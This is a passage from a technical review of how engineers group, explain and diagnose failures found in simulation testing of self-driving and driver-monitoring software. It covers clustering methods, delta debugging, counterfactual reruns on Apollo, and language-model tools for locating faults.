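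Finding more failures did not always mean finding more groups of similar failures. For the second network, the genetic search over starting conditions found 31 per cent more failures on average than a random search. Across both networks, it found only about 10 per cent more groups, and this difference was not statistically significant.

### Grouping the images that a network misreads

Engineers also test perception networks on single images. A network may give wrong answers for thousands of images in a test, more than anyone has time to look at. In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) introduced HUDD, a method that groups these images by how the network arrived at its answer.

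HUDD measures how much each neuron contributed to the wrong answer, which is called the neuron's relevance. It starts at the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. The relevance values for one layer form a *heatmap*. The heatmap for one layer of AlexNet, a standard image network, contains 43,264 numbers. HUDD defines the distance between two images as the straight-line distance between their heatmaps.

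Each image starts as its own group. The program repeatedly merges the two groups that, when combined, least increase the variation within groups. It then chooses the number of groups beyond which having more would bring little improvement. It does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the most compact groups. An engineer then looks at a few images from each group and tries to see what they have in common.

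HUDD needs access to the network's internals, which a car maker may not have if a supplier built the network. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues therefore developed SAFE, which uses only the images (*Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction*, 2022). A second network, already trained on a large collection of everyday pictures, turns each image into 512 features. Principal component analysis, which combines correlated features, reduces these to 256.

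SAFE forms its groups with the DBSCAN algorithm, which finds dense regions. An image is a core point if a minimum number of images lie within a set distance of it. Core points within that distance of one another belong to the same group, along with any other images that close to them. DBSCAN treats the remaining images as noise and leaves them out. If ten images show an eye in an unusual position, they can form a group when the minimum is ten, but they count as noise when it is eleven. A rare failure can therefore disappear from the results, whereas Dynasto would place it in a group with other failures.

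The two studies used the same six tasks. IEE, the company that supplied the emergency braking system described earlier, was developing four of the networks to monitor drivers through a camera inside the car. Only the traffic sign network processes images of the road.

| Task | Wrong answers (HUDD study) | Groups, HUDD | Groups, SAFE (median) | Groups with a plausible cause, HUDD | Groups with a plausible cause, SAFE (median) |
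|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 5,371 | 16 | 25 | 87% | 86% |
| Open or closed eyes | 506 | 14 | 26 | 57% | 100% |
| Head position | 1,580 | 17 | 24 | 88% | 90% |
| Points on the face | 1,554 | 71 | 64 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Eyeglasses | 838 | 14 | 2 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Traffic signs | 2,317 | 20 | 9 | Not tested | Not tested |

SAFE's figure for points on the face comes from a single run. HUDD's percentage for gaze direction represents 13 of 15 groups, although the paper reports 16 groups elsewhere.

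With HUDD, an engineer who looks at five images per group inspects between 1.5 and 23 per cent of the images that produced wrong answers. But the number of groups depends on the method. For eyeglasses, HUDD found 14 groups and SAFE found two, so neither number can be read directly as a count of causes.

The researchers used the settings of the simulator that had drawn the images to decide whether a group had a plausible cause. They first listed values of these settings that were likely to confuse the network, such as a gaze angle on the border between "top left" and "top centre". A group passed if one of the listed settings varied at least 50 per cent less within the group than among all the wrong answers, and if the setting's average within the group was close to a listed value.

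The second condition is easy to meet. For the gaze angle, the borders are 45 degrees apart and "close" means within a quarter of that distance (11.25 degrees), so half of all possible angles are close to a border. Small groups can also meet the first condition by chance, especially when there are several settings to choose from. SAFE got its perfect score for open or closed eyes with almost twice as many groups as HUDD, and Attaoui and colleagues acknowledge that smaller groups are more likely to contain similar images.

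The researchers also counted how many of the listed values appeared in at least one group. SAFE covered 92 per cent of the values for gaze direction, 64 per cent for eyes and 80 per cent for head position, compared with 71, 50 and 60 per cent for HUDD. An engineer who relied on the groups could therefore miss some of the situations the researchers had expected to cause errors.

Grouping can also reveal unexpected causes. Two of HUDD's head-position groups failed the test, but Fahmy and colleagues saw white teeth in every image from both groups, and none of the training images showed teeth. In another group, the eyes looked straight ahead, a gaze the network had no category for. The network had given different wrong answers to these images, so sorting them by answer would have separated them.

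The first of these two groups needs new training images, while the second needs a new category. Neither method identifies which repair a group needs. Attaoui and colleagues write that SAFE has no mechanism to determine the underlying cause, and they advise engineers to inspect the groups for major problems before retraining.

The researchers also tested whether people could see what the images in a group had in common. They showed 19 doctoral students sets of 5, 10 and 15 images from different groups, with a list of possible descriptions. The students chose correctly 89, 84 and 74 per cent of the time, respectively. The decline was not statistically significant, but the researchers suggest that larger sets may contain more images that do not fit. An engineer has a harder task, because there is no list of descriptions to choose from.

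### From groups to expressions

Engineers looking at images may notice that the driver's head is turned but overlook the angle of the light. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, a method that instead describes each group of similar failures by its simulator settings. It can do this even for photographs, which have no settings of their own.

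SEDE starts with HUDD's groups and runs three genetic searches for each. The first generates simulated images whose heatmaps resemble those of the group but whose settings vary as much as possible. The second looks for similar images that the network gets wrong. The third changes each of these as little as possible until the network gets it right. A rule-learning algorithm called PART then finds the settings that separate the images the network gets wrong from those it gets right. Pairing each failure with a similar success helps PART locate the border between the two.

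In the paper's worked example, the result contains 11 comparisons joined by "and", "or" and "not". Let X be the angle by which the head is raised, Y the angle by which it is turned and Z the angle by which it is tilted. By ordinary logic, the whole expression reduces to

X > 10 ∧ (Y > 50.34 ∨ (Y ≥ 13.34 ∧ Z > 60)).

In English, the description is "the driver looks up by more than 10 degrees and either turns the head more than 50 degrees, or turns it at least 13 degrees and tilts it more than 60." An engineer could use this description, but not a folder of images, to estimate how often the situation arises in real driving. The printed version is much harder to read, although a program could simplify it.

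SEDE adds the condition on X. PART omits any setting whose range is the same for right and wrong answers, and SEDE adds those ranges because a shared feature may still help to define the situation. The feature may equally have nothing to do with the error. The simulators have 13 and 23 settings, so the full description of a group can include many irrelevant limits.

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on three networks, using 31 groups of misread photographs. They report that accuracy fell by up to 80 per cent within the regions SEDE described, and that retraining on images from those regions raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points. The photographs used to test head position all showed one person, so some groups may reflect that person's face.

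The simulator also could not reproduce every group, and SEDE cannot describe a group that its simulator cannot reproduce. For one head-position network, an average of 70 per cent of the images from the first search belonged to the intended group. The standard deviation is what would result if 70 per cent of the searches succeeded completely and the other 30 per cent produced no suitable images. On average, the three searches took 80 hours with the simpler simulator and 400 with the more detailed one.

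### Maps with named axes

In Dynasto, HUDD and SAFE, somebody has to name the groups after the program has formed them. To build a feature map, the researcher instead starts by choosing two or more properties that people can name, then divides each into ranges to form a grid. Every test belongs to one cell.

Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) used this approach in *DeepHyperion* to test a network that recognises handwritten digits and another that keeps a simulated car in its lane. For the car, the map's axes include the number of turns in the road and the variation in the steering angle. The search fills as much of the map as it can, and each cell keeps the test that came closest to failure or failed most clearly. A later version, *DeepHyperion-CS*, builds on more promising tests, and another, *DeepAtash*, concentrates on cells that the developer selects.

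An engineer can read a failure pattern directly from such a map, for example "the car leaves its lane on roads with many turns". The map also shows where the search found nothing, which helps a safety assessor see what the search may have missed. An empty cell can mean that the combination is impossible or that the search failed to reach it.

The map can only show differences along its axes. A map of HUDD's wrong answers by head angle and lighting would have scattered the images with visible teeth across the grid. Adding more axes soon makes the map unreadable. If each property is divided into ten ranges, two properties give 100 cells and five give 100,000.

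### Whether similar failures share a cause

SEDE explicitly assumes that all images in a group show the same triggering conditions, and HUDD and SAFE call their groups "root cause clusters". But similarity alone does not show that failures share a root cause. Two cars may both hit a vehicle that cuts in and brakes, one because its perception module detected the vehicle late and the other because its planning module predicted that the vehicle would speed up. Dynasto would give both crashes the same codes. A single fault in predicting other drivers could also cause a rear-end collision in one run and a sideways collision in another.

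The choice of features affects how likely such mistakes are. HUDD compares heatmaps of the network's reactions to the images, while SAFE compares the images themselves. Two images may look alike because they show the same face, even if the face had nothing to do with either error. Two similar heatmaps show only that the same neurons were involved, and the fault may lie in the training data.

Retraining can indirectly test whether HUDD's groups correspond to causes. If they do, new training images that resemble the groups should correct more errors than images chosen without using the groups. HUDD raised the accuracy of the head-position network from 44.1 to 68.1 per cent, but the better of two methods that ignored the groups reached 66.7 per cent. Across the six networks, HUDD beat the better alternative by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from retraining itself,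 so this result only weakly supports the idea that each group has its own cause.

A more direct test uses failures whose causes the researchers already know. They can measure *purity*, the share of a group that has the group's most common cause. If a group contains 18 blurred images and two dark ones, its purity is 90 per cent. High purity is not enough, because a program that put every image in a separate group would score 100 per cent. Researchers must also check that each known cause has a group and that failures with the same cause are not spread over too many groups.

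*Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-Processing DNNs through Clustering-Based Approaches* (2024), by the four researchers behind SAFE, compared 99 combinations of features, reduction methods and clustering algorithms in this kind of test. The best combination kept SAFE's pre-trained network and DBSCAN but replaced principal component analysis with UMAP, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. Its groups consisted almost entirely of images from the same failure scenario, even when the scenario was rare.

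This is the strongest evidence for the assumption, but it comes from single images, where a cause such as blur is visible. In a driving run, the error may come many steps before the collision and not appear in the events that Dynasto records. Humeniuk and colleagues did not plant known faults in their driving networks, so their 12 groups are patterns of behaviour whose causes remain untested.

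## Experiments that rerun a failure to find its cause

Grouping failures can suggest a cause, but engineers need a new simulation to check it. They change one condition, rerun the failure and see whether the car still crashes. If it doesn't, the original crash would not have happened but for the condition they changed. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and computer scientists call the relationship counterfactual causation.

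One crash can have several causes in this sense. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) analyses accidents involving Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. In one type of accident, Apollo hit a car that was creeping through a junction at 0.98 metres per second. Apollo treats anything slower than 0.99 metres per second as stationary, so it expected the other car to stay where it was. The collision did not happen when the other car drove at 1.2 metres per second, or when the researchers lowered Apollo's threshold to 0.5 metres per second.

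The other car's speed is a cause in the surroundings, the wrong prediction is a cause in a software module, and the threshold is a cause in the configuration, the settings that engineers can change without rewriting the code. A tester creating similar tests needs to know the speed, a manager assigning the repair needs to know the module, and the engineer making the repair needs to know the setting.

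### Delta debugging

*Delta debugging* applies the but-for test to a long list of possible causes. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed it for ordinary software, and Shaw and colleagues note that many later debugging methods build on it. Applied to a disturbance trajectory, it works as follows:

1. Divide the disturbances into two parts of about equal size.
2. Rerun the test with each part alone. If the car crashes, discard all the other disturbances and return to step 1.
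3. Otherwise, leave out each part in turn. If the car still crashes, discard that part and repeat steps 2 and 3 with the parts that remain.
4. Otherwise, divide the disturbances into twice as many parts, or into single disturbances if there are too few, and return to step 2. Stop when every part is a single disturbance and the crash needs them all.

To leave out a disturbance, the program replaces it with "no disturbance" at that time step.

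Suppose that a search returns a left-turn crash with nine disturbances, numbered in order of time. The first two are the major speed-ups described earlier, and the other seven make no difference. Delta debugging needs four reruns:

| Rerun | Disturbances kept | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Crash | Discard 5 to 9 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | Crash | Discard 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 1 | No crash | Keep 2 |
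| 4 | 2 | No crash | Keep 1 |

The search was quick because the two important disturbances were next to each other. If disturbances 2 and 7 had mattered instead, neither half of the list would cause a crash alone, and the same procedure would take 16 reruns. Leaving out each of the nine disturbances in turn would take 11 reruns, including two to check the result. Halving saves more reruns when the list is long and few entries matter. If a single number caused the crash in a crosswalk run of 90 numbers, delta debugging would find it in at most 14 reruns.

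Delta debugging guarantees only that the crash needs every disturbance left at the end, so a different, shorter list might also cause a crash. It also cannot shorten the list of evenly spread sensor errors described earlier, because that crash needs all of them. The engineer would make more than 50 reruns and end with the same 15 errors.

### Removing road users

Arcaini, Ishikawa and Zhang (2022) simplify the scene instead of the disturbances. They had written test generators for an industrial partner's path planner, and the failing scenarios often included vehicles that had nothing to do with the failure. Their program removes some of the road users, reruns the test and checks whether the same failure occurs, repeating this until it has the smallest set that produces the failure.

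The researchers compared removing road users one at a time, removing them by halves, and using a strategy that adapts as the search proceeds. Halving usually needed the fewest attempts, although the adaptive strategy sometimes did better. Because each attempt requires a simulation, other researchers have proposed using a fast approximate model of the simulator to choose the most promising removals.

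The result tells an engineer which road users to watch, but not what the software did wrong in response to them.

### Replacing a module's output

In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) look for the cause inside the driving software, Apollo, whose modules send one another messages at least ten times per second. To test a suspicious message, the researchers replace it with the one a perfect module would have sent. They cannot delete it, because the next module needs it as input.

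The simulator can supply most of these ideal messages. It already knows the position of everything in the scene, which gives ideal perception and localisation. Other road users follow paths fixed before the run, so it also knows where they will go. To imitate ideal control, it moves the car exactly along the planned path. Nobody has an ideal planner, so the program has to identify planning errors by elimination:

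1. Make everything except planning ideal and rerun the test. If the failure remains, blame the planning module.
2. Otherwise, make perception, prediction, control and localisation ideal one at a time. Blame the first module whose replacement prevents the failure.
3. For a module other than planning, search for the last message at which a correction would have been in time. If ideal messages from number i onwards prevent the failure, but ideal messages from number i + 1 onwards do not, report message i.

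A run of one or two minutes contains 600 to 1,200 messages per module. Finding message i by repeated halving would take about ten reruns, so a complete diagnosis should take about 12 to 15. For planning, the program needs only the first rerun. It then checks the recorded plans and reports the first one that breaks a driving rule.

Wan and colleagues tested the program on Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, using eight real bugs and a larger set of faults they had inserted. It identified the right module every time and the right message in every case except one inserted control fault, where it was off by less than a second. Diagnosis took 2.2 to 3.8 minutes for real planning bugs and 17.2 minutes for the one real perception bug. Inserted faults outside planning took 15 to 20 minutes on average. For comparison, an experienced team member often needed half a day or a day to understand one run.

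Seven of the eight real bugs were in the planning module, so a program that always blamed planning would have been right seven times. The inserted faults better test whether the method can tell modules apart, but only one of them was in localisation.

Elimination can also identify the planner as the cause of a crash that no planner could have avoided, and these tests do not address this weakness. If a pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop, the collision still happens when everything except planning is ideal, so the first step would attribute it to the planner. An engineer should therefore check that a failure is valid before running the diagnosis.

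### From the surroundings to a setting

Feng and colleagues change the surroundings to find the setting that caused an accident. Their program replays the accident and uses a genetic algorithm to search for a way to prevent it by slightly changing other road users, traffic lights, buildings or the weather. The search favours changes to objects close to the car and in front of it. It also tries to keep everyone's movements similar to the original, because otherwise it could prevent most collisions by stopping all the traffic.

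The program now has one run with the accident and a similar run without it. It compares the modules' messages in the two runs, looks for the moment when each module's messages begin to differ more than before, and works backwards from the control module. For the creeping car, the changes came at these times:

- control at 7.1 seconds, the moment of the accident;
- planning at 7.0 seconds;
- prediction at 4.5 seconds.

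The program links two modules if the change in one comes no more than three seconds before the change in the next. It therefore traced the accident to the prediction module. The evidence was weak, because the prediction messages already differed a great deal before the change, and the measured difference rose only from 28.9 to 30.7.

A second genetic search then changes the suspected module's settings until the accident disappears, while keeping the car's path up to the accident nearly the same. Apollo has 1,114 settings, and the first comparison narrows the search to at most 222 of them. Feng and colleagues report an average reduction of 85.8 per cent, but this average counts every module equally, including control, which has only 55 settings and to which they traced no type of accident. For planning, the module they blamed most often, the reduction is 80 per cent.

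The study used 144 known accidents from earlier research, divided into 12 types, three of which accounted for 116 of the accidents. Most involved Apollo in LGSVL, and the rest involved LAV, a research system, in the CARLA simulator. The program found a setting for ten types. The other two were collisions in which another vehicle hit the stationary car from the side or behind, and collisions with kerbs or plants when the car had no possible route to its destination. Changing a setting could not help in these two types because the software lacked the necessary feature.

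The search for a setting took 76 per cent of the running time. When the researchers skipped the step that identifies the module, they found no setting within 12 hours.

### When the setting is not the fault

Changing a setting can prevent an accident even when that setting isn't what an engineer should repair. In one LAV accident, the car stopped on the road because it reacted to a traffic light meant for another direction. The program prevented this by raising the probability needed for braking from 0.1 to 0.9, but the car would then brake for a red light only if its network estimated a probability above 0.9.

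Feng and colleagues examined another such case. A large truck turned left on a wet road and skidded, and Apollo hit it. The program found that either turning the truck by 10 degrees or raising a safety margin from 0.1 to 1.0 prevented the collision. The second result led the researchers to the code that used the margin, and they found the real error nearby. Apollo assumed that the truck pointed along its path, but the skidding truck stood at an angle and blocked more of the road. When they made Apollo use the truck's actual direction, the car stopped and waited. Raising the margin had prevented the collision without fixing this error, and they warn that it could cause needless stops elsewhere.

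The module-based and setting-based methods also appear to have found the same weakness. Apollo sometimes stopped in front of two obstacles although it had room to pass between them. Wan and colleagues traced the problem to planning, then compared the code that ran during the faulty decision with the code that ran during a similar normal one. This narrowed some 400,000 lines to 53, including the check on whether the gap was wide enough. Feng and colleagues found that the car got through if they moved one parked vehicle by five centimetres or reduced the required side clearance from 0.6 to 0.2 metres. Wan and colleagues think the real problem is that the clearance never adapts to the situation, which neither change would fix.

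### Diagnosis without a rerun

*ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) searches a recording of an accident for errors without running the simulation again. It first removes parts of the recording that seem irrelevant. This shortened the recordings by 62 per cent on average and kept 94 per cent of the critical moments.

The program then draws the car's plan at each moment as a curve of distance against time. Another vehicle appears as a block covering the part of the road it will occupy and the time it will be there. A plan that crosses a block leads to a collision. The recording also contains what happened next, so the program can draw both the block where the software expected the vehicle to be and the block where it actually went. If the plan avoids the expected block but crosses the actual one, the prediction was wrong. If the prediction was right and the plan still crosses a block,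 the planning was wrong. If the plan was safe but the car did not follow it, the car was out of control, for example because it skidded.

The program found at least one such error in 103 of 110 recordings of Apollo accidents. It found 264 errors in total, or about 2.6 per explained accident. "Out of control" appeared 103 times. If the researchers counted it once per recording, it was part of every explanation and so does little to distinguish one accident from another. In a separate set of 1,206 accidents with inserted faults, the program identified 96 per cent of those caused by prediction errors and 86 per cent of those caused by planning errors.

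An error that appears in the recording may not have caused the crash, which might have happened without it. In the researchers' main example, Apollo did not correctly predict another vehicle's path until its own car was less than 14 metres away and travelling at 39 kilometres per hour. They conclude that Apollo had too little time and space to yield. To stop within 14 metres, however, the car would have had to brake at about 4.2 metres per second squared, which is possible on a dry road. A rerun with perfect braking from that moment could show whether the late prediction had made the crash unavoidable.

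Engineers sometimes have only a recording of a failure. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026), in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, point out that methods such as that of Feng and colleagues need a scenario that a simulator can replay, and that a fault in a working mining truck doesn't come with one. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, also avoid new simulations, partly because of the resources they require.

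| Study | Where it looks for a cause | Tests | Main result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcaini and colleagues | Surroundings | Scenarios for an industrial path planner | Smallest set of road users that produces the failure | One rerun per attempt |
| Wan and colleagues | Module, then one message | 8 real bugs and a set of inserted faults | Right module every time, one wrong message | About 2 to 20 minutes; up to about 15 reruns (estimate) |
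| Feng and colleagues | Surroundings, then module, then setting | 144 accidents of 12 types | A setting for 10 types | No setting within 12 hours unless the module is identified first |
| Sun and colleagues | Errors in prediction, planning or control | 110 accidents, and 1,206 with inserted faults | Errors found in 103 of the 110 | No reruns |

### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose an oncoming driver signals misleadingly and also speeds up, and either action alone would cause a crash. The self-driving car still crashes if the engineer removes only the signal or only the speed-up, so by the but-for test, neither action caused the crash. Delta debugging would report one of them, depending on the order of its reruns, and discard the other without warning.

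The method of Wan and colleagues also fails when perception and prediction each contain an error that is enough to cause the crash. Replacing only one of them never prevents the crash, so the method doesn't identify either module as the cause. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a single faulty module, but argue that two are very unlikely. Because Waymo's cars had driven up to 18,000 miles between interventions by a human driver, they put the chance of triggering a particular bug within a mile at less than one in 18,000, and the chance of triggering two at about one in 18,000². But this calculation describes ordinary miles driven by mature software. A search algorithm looks for the worst situations, often in tests of software that is still under development, and one difficult situation can expose two weaknesses at once. A method published in 2025 doesn't assume a single faulty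 module, and looks for several along the path that information takes through the software.

Other causes work only in combination. A perception module may detect a pedestrian slightly late while the planner leaves slightly too little room, so that correcting either would prevent the crash. Wan and colleagues' program would attribute the crash to perception, because the planner avoids it once everything else is ideal. Someone who began with a better planner would attribute it to planning. Both answers pass the but-for test, so the engineer must decide which module failed to meet its own requirements.

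In a closed-loop run, a small change can alter everything that follows. If a new setting makes the car reach the crosswalk half a second later, the pedestrian may already have crossed, even though the setting had nothing to do with the car's failure to brake. Feng and colleagues reduce this risk by rejecting changes that alter the car's path before the last moments. Wan and colleagues cannot find the same message in two runs, so they match messages sent when the car had nearly the same position, speed and acceleration. Their method picked one wrong message, probably because the car never returned to some of the original states in a rerun.

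Flaky tests can also mislead the engineer. Chen and Garcia attribute flakiness to random events while the driving software runs. If a crash recurs in only 80 per cent of unchanged reruns, a useless change will seem to prevent it one time in five. Wan and colleagues suggest repeating each rerun and combining the results, which multiplies the number of simulations needed.

Finally, a change that prevents one failure can create another. Delta debugging is vulnerable to this because disturbances can cancel one another. In the uniform sampling described earlier, about ten of 500 left-turn runs should have begun with two major speed-ups, yet only about four crashed. The numbers are small, but later slowdowns probably prevented some crashes. Removing a slowdown from a failing run could therefore cause a different kind of crash, and a test oracle that checks only for "crash" would count it as the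 original failure.

Feng and colleagues checked their new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs. With every new setting, the car completed more of them successfully than with the old one. This makes it less likely that the new settings do net harm in similar situations, but a setting that raises the overall success rate can still cause some new failures. The check also provides little evidence about situations unlike the original accidents, such as when the car that brakes only if it is 90 per cent sure meets a real red light.

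### Why the shortest failure may be unrealistic

In the left-turn model, removing irrelevant disturbances makes a run easier to read and, as shown earlier, more probable. The gain in probability depends on the time steps being independent.

The pedestrian's accelerations at the crosswalk are not independent. Suppose each one depends only on the one before it, with the correlation of 0.88 mentioned earlier, and the pedestrian accelerates by one standard deviation in three successive steps. If delta debugging sets the middle value to zero, the list becomes one entry shorter, but the sequence becomes about 48 times less probable. People rarely stop accelerating for a fifth of a second and then start again.

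Removing road users can have a similar effect. A driver who brakes hard behind a queue is behaving normally, but if the program removes the queue and the driver still follows the recorded path, the braking has no visible cause. The simplified scene may still expose a real weakness in how the car under test responds to hard braking, and an engineer can find that weakness more easily with two vehicles than with ten. But a safety assessor who sees only the simplified scene may dismiss the failure as absurd or greatly underestimate how often it could happen. Engineers who shorten a failure should therefore keep the original run and use it to judge how realistic and probable the failure is.

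## Experiments with language models that diagnose failures

A rerun can confirm the cause of a failure, but somebody first has to suggest what to change. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read the record of a failed run and write an explanation in plain English within minutes.

A plausible explanation still has to be confirmed. Researchers can rerun the failure, or compare the explanation with a fault that they planted or that engineers have already repaired. Most of the studies below rely on such known faults or on human judgement.

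### Turning a run into text

A few minutes of driving can produce gigabytes of data, far more than a language model can process at once, so researchers have to choose which data to give it.

*DiaVio* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) describes each crash in a standard form that a language model can diagnose. A program fills in the road type, speed limit, weather and traffic lights from the simulator. For each vehicle, it adds the lane, the speed, the side of the impact, whether the driver braked and which traffic rules the driver broke. The model then identifies the vehicle responsible and the type of crash, and gives a reason for each. Real accidents fit the same form, so the researchers could train and test models on 9,365 reports from the American road safety agency, after GPT-4 had converted them. In a sample of 369, GPT-4 got the vehicle details right 85 per cent of the time.

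The form contains nothing about the driving software, so a model can infer from it that the car failed to brake, but not which module made the error.

Zheng and colleagues keep the messages that the modules sent each other. Their program, HINT, puts them on a common timeline and uses STL formulas to find the period when the car broke a requirement. It also draws the scene from above, and a model that accepts images as input writes a description from the drawing and the measurements.

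The model next proposes hypotheses, such as "the prediction module misjudged the vehicle ahead". For each, it selects a prepared script that retrieves the relevant data. It checks whether the module's output fits its inputs, the map and what happened afterwards, and decides whether an error started the failure, resulted from an earlier error or was unrelated to the failure.

Seegers and colleagues worked with recordings from Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Ordinary programs search them for error messages and unusual signals, and a language model condenses the results into a short timeline. This costs less than half as much as having several models search the recording separately. But the timeline may omit a cause that produces no unusual signal, such as a message that never arrived.

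### Deciding who was to blame

Lu and colleagues wanted to remove crashes that the car under test did not cause. They cite an earlier study in which a search produced 1,109 crashes in 240 hours, all of them the fault of other vehicles.

Researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. Two search programs then produced 211 simulated crashes. Two of the researchers judged each crash separately and settled disagreements with a third. This took three days, compared with two hours for the model.

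The model named the same responsible vehicle as the researchers in 198 of the 211 crashes, or 94 per cent. A program that always blamed the other vehicle would have agreed with them in 76 per cent. In all 13 errors, another vehicle cut in closely and the model blamed the car under test for hitting it from behind. The model therefore kept every crash that the researchers attributed to the car, along with 13 that they considered invalid. An engineer would probably rather review some invalid failures than lose valid ones. Who is responsible for a crash after a close cut-in depends on how much room one thinks the car needed, as with Dynasto's safe distance.

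The model agreed with the researchers on the type of crash in 96 per cent of cases. Always answering "front-to-side" would have scored 76 per cent.

Training raised the model's accuracy on the real accident reports from 81 to 87 per cent for identifying the responsible vehicle, and from 76 to 85 per cent for the type of crash. For the simulated crashes, Lu and colleagues compared the trained model only with their own judgements. The form already lists broken traffic rules and the side of the impact, so a few fixed rules might also have done well. The results are for Llama 2 and don't show what current models can do.

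The evidence that the model's reasons are correct is weaker. Lu and colleagues measured how closely each reason resembled the one in the accident report, but only where the model had named the right vehicle, and similar sentences can give different causes. The researchers who had judged the simulated crashes also read the model's reasons and found them helpful, but said that some were misleading.

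### Finding the faulty code

An engineer who knows which vehicle was responsible still has to find the fault. In one real bug, Baidu's Apollo software failed to overtake an almost stationary vehicle because the prediction module predicted that the vehicle would get in the way. The module has more than 29,000 lines of code, and the error was in a filter that discarded correct predictions about nearby vehicles.

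After choosing a module, HINT lists the tasks that the module would have carried out in that situation. For each task, the model reads the design documents without the code and writes down what the task should do. Separately, it reads the code without the documents and writes down what the task actually does. HINT compares the two accounts and calculates a suspicion score:

S = p₀ + (V − p₀) × D × C

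V, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the largest mismatch between the accounts, with extra weight for safety. D measures how well the documents support the first account, and C is the share of the relevant code that the model analysed. The starting value, p₀, is 1 divided by the number of tasks.

With ten tasks, p₀ is 0.1. A mismatch of 0.9 with D = 0.5 and C = 0.8 gives a score of 0.42. If the documents are poorer and D is 0.2, the score falls to about 0.23. HINT discards tasks that score below 0.3, so the rule that prevents false alarms can also hide a real fault in a badly documented task.

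Zheng and colleagues tested HINT in 2026 on 63 planted faults and nine real bugs from Apollo's history. They kept a case only if the current software passed the test and the faulty version failed it, which established that the failure would not have happened but for the known fault. The main model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. For comparison, they ran Claude Code, a general programming assistant, with the same model, both with and without HINT's diagnostic scripts. The table shows how often each program ranked the faulty code near the top. A class is a unit of code that groups related functions.

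| Program | Planted faults: class ranked first | Planted faults: class in top 5 | Planted faults: function in top 10 | Real bugs: class ranked first | Real bugs: class in top 5 | Real bugs: function in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 25% | 29% | 25% | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Claude Code with scripts | 40% | 56% | 63% | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| HINT | 43% | 67% | 81% | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

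The paper's headline result for real bugs, 77.8 per cent, means that HINT found seven out of nine, only two more than Claude Code. The paper reports that HINT ranked the right class first for four of the nine bugs, but another of its tables gives two, and the paper does not explain the difference. The planted faults are better evidence because there are more of them. But when the researchers told both programs which module was faulty, Claude Code ranked the right class first in 57 per cent of the planted cases, compared with 46 per cent for HINT.

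Zheng and colleagues also removed parts of HINT and repeated the test on the real bugs. Without the written description of the scene, HINT identified the right module in three cases instead of eight. They gave two other versions the correct module as a starting point. The version that could not narrow the code to what would have run placed the right class in the top five for only two bugs. The version that read the documents and code together, instead of comparing separate accounts, did so for three.

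Changing the model made less difference. HINT again placed the right class in the top five for seven of the nine bugs with GPT-5.4, and for six with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GLM-5. The real bugs come from public changes to Apollo's code, including one from 2017, so any of these models may have seen the corrected code in training.

Seegers and colleagues had less reason to worry about this because Volvo's code is private. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, a later version than the one in HINT, on 12 past incidents and gave it the code as it stood just before each repair. Up to five sessions of the model, called analysts, studied the same timeline by different methods. One worked backwards from the failure through its possible causes, one looked for alternative explanations, one traced the code and one checked recent changes to it. The fifth examined any theory in the original fault report. Another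 session rated the combined hypotheses, and a formula ranked them, giving extra weight to those that several analysts had reached.

The table compares this system with a single session that had the same model and tools.

| Correct location | Several analysts: first hypothesis | Several analysts: top three | Single session: first hypothesis | Single session: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
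| File | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Function | 5 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

The median cost was $8.69 per incident with several analysts and $0.94 with one session. Seegers and colleagues acknowledge that a difference of two incidents could come from chance variation between runs.

The researchers assessed each analyst by deleting the hypotheses it had contributed to and checking what remained, rather than rerunning the system without it. Without the hypotheses that the analyst working backwards from the failure had contributed to, the best location would have been less precise in eight incidents. The analyst that checked recent changes proposed a cause in only one incident, and that cause was wrong.

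### The right location with the wrong explanation

Two engineers from the team that develops the trucks' driving software compared the top three explanations for each incident with the actual repair. One engineer accepted at least one explanation in nine of the 12 incidents, and the other did so in only four.

In three incidents, the system named a file or module that the repair had changed, but neither engineer accepted its explanation. In another incident, the repair had changed 17 files and the system named none of the right locations, but both engineers accepted its first explanation. A correct location is therefore poor evidence that the explanation is correct. This also limits what the HINT results can show, because they measure only whether the program found the faulty code.

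In one incident, a truck sometimes drove onto the edge of a ramp, beside a drop it was supposed to avoid, because briefly exceeding its speed limit had switched off its search for dangerous terrain. The person who reported the fault blamed the speed control, and all three explanations from the single session followed that wrong theory. One of the separate analysts, working without that theory, found the real cause, but the system ranked it third because no other analyst had found it. The first-ranked explanation named none of the code that the repair had changed. One engineer accepted that explanation too, even though the repair was available for comparison, as it would not be for a new failure.

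Seegers and colleagues also asked two models to judge the explanations. GPT-5.6 Terra accepted at least one explanation for five incidents, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for nine. Claude Sonnet 5 had also written the explanations, so its judgments were hardly an independent check.

### Whether the original cause survives in new scenarios

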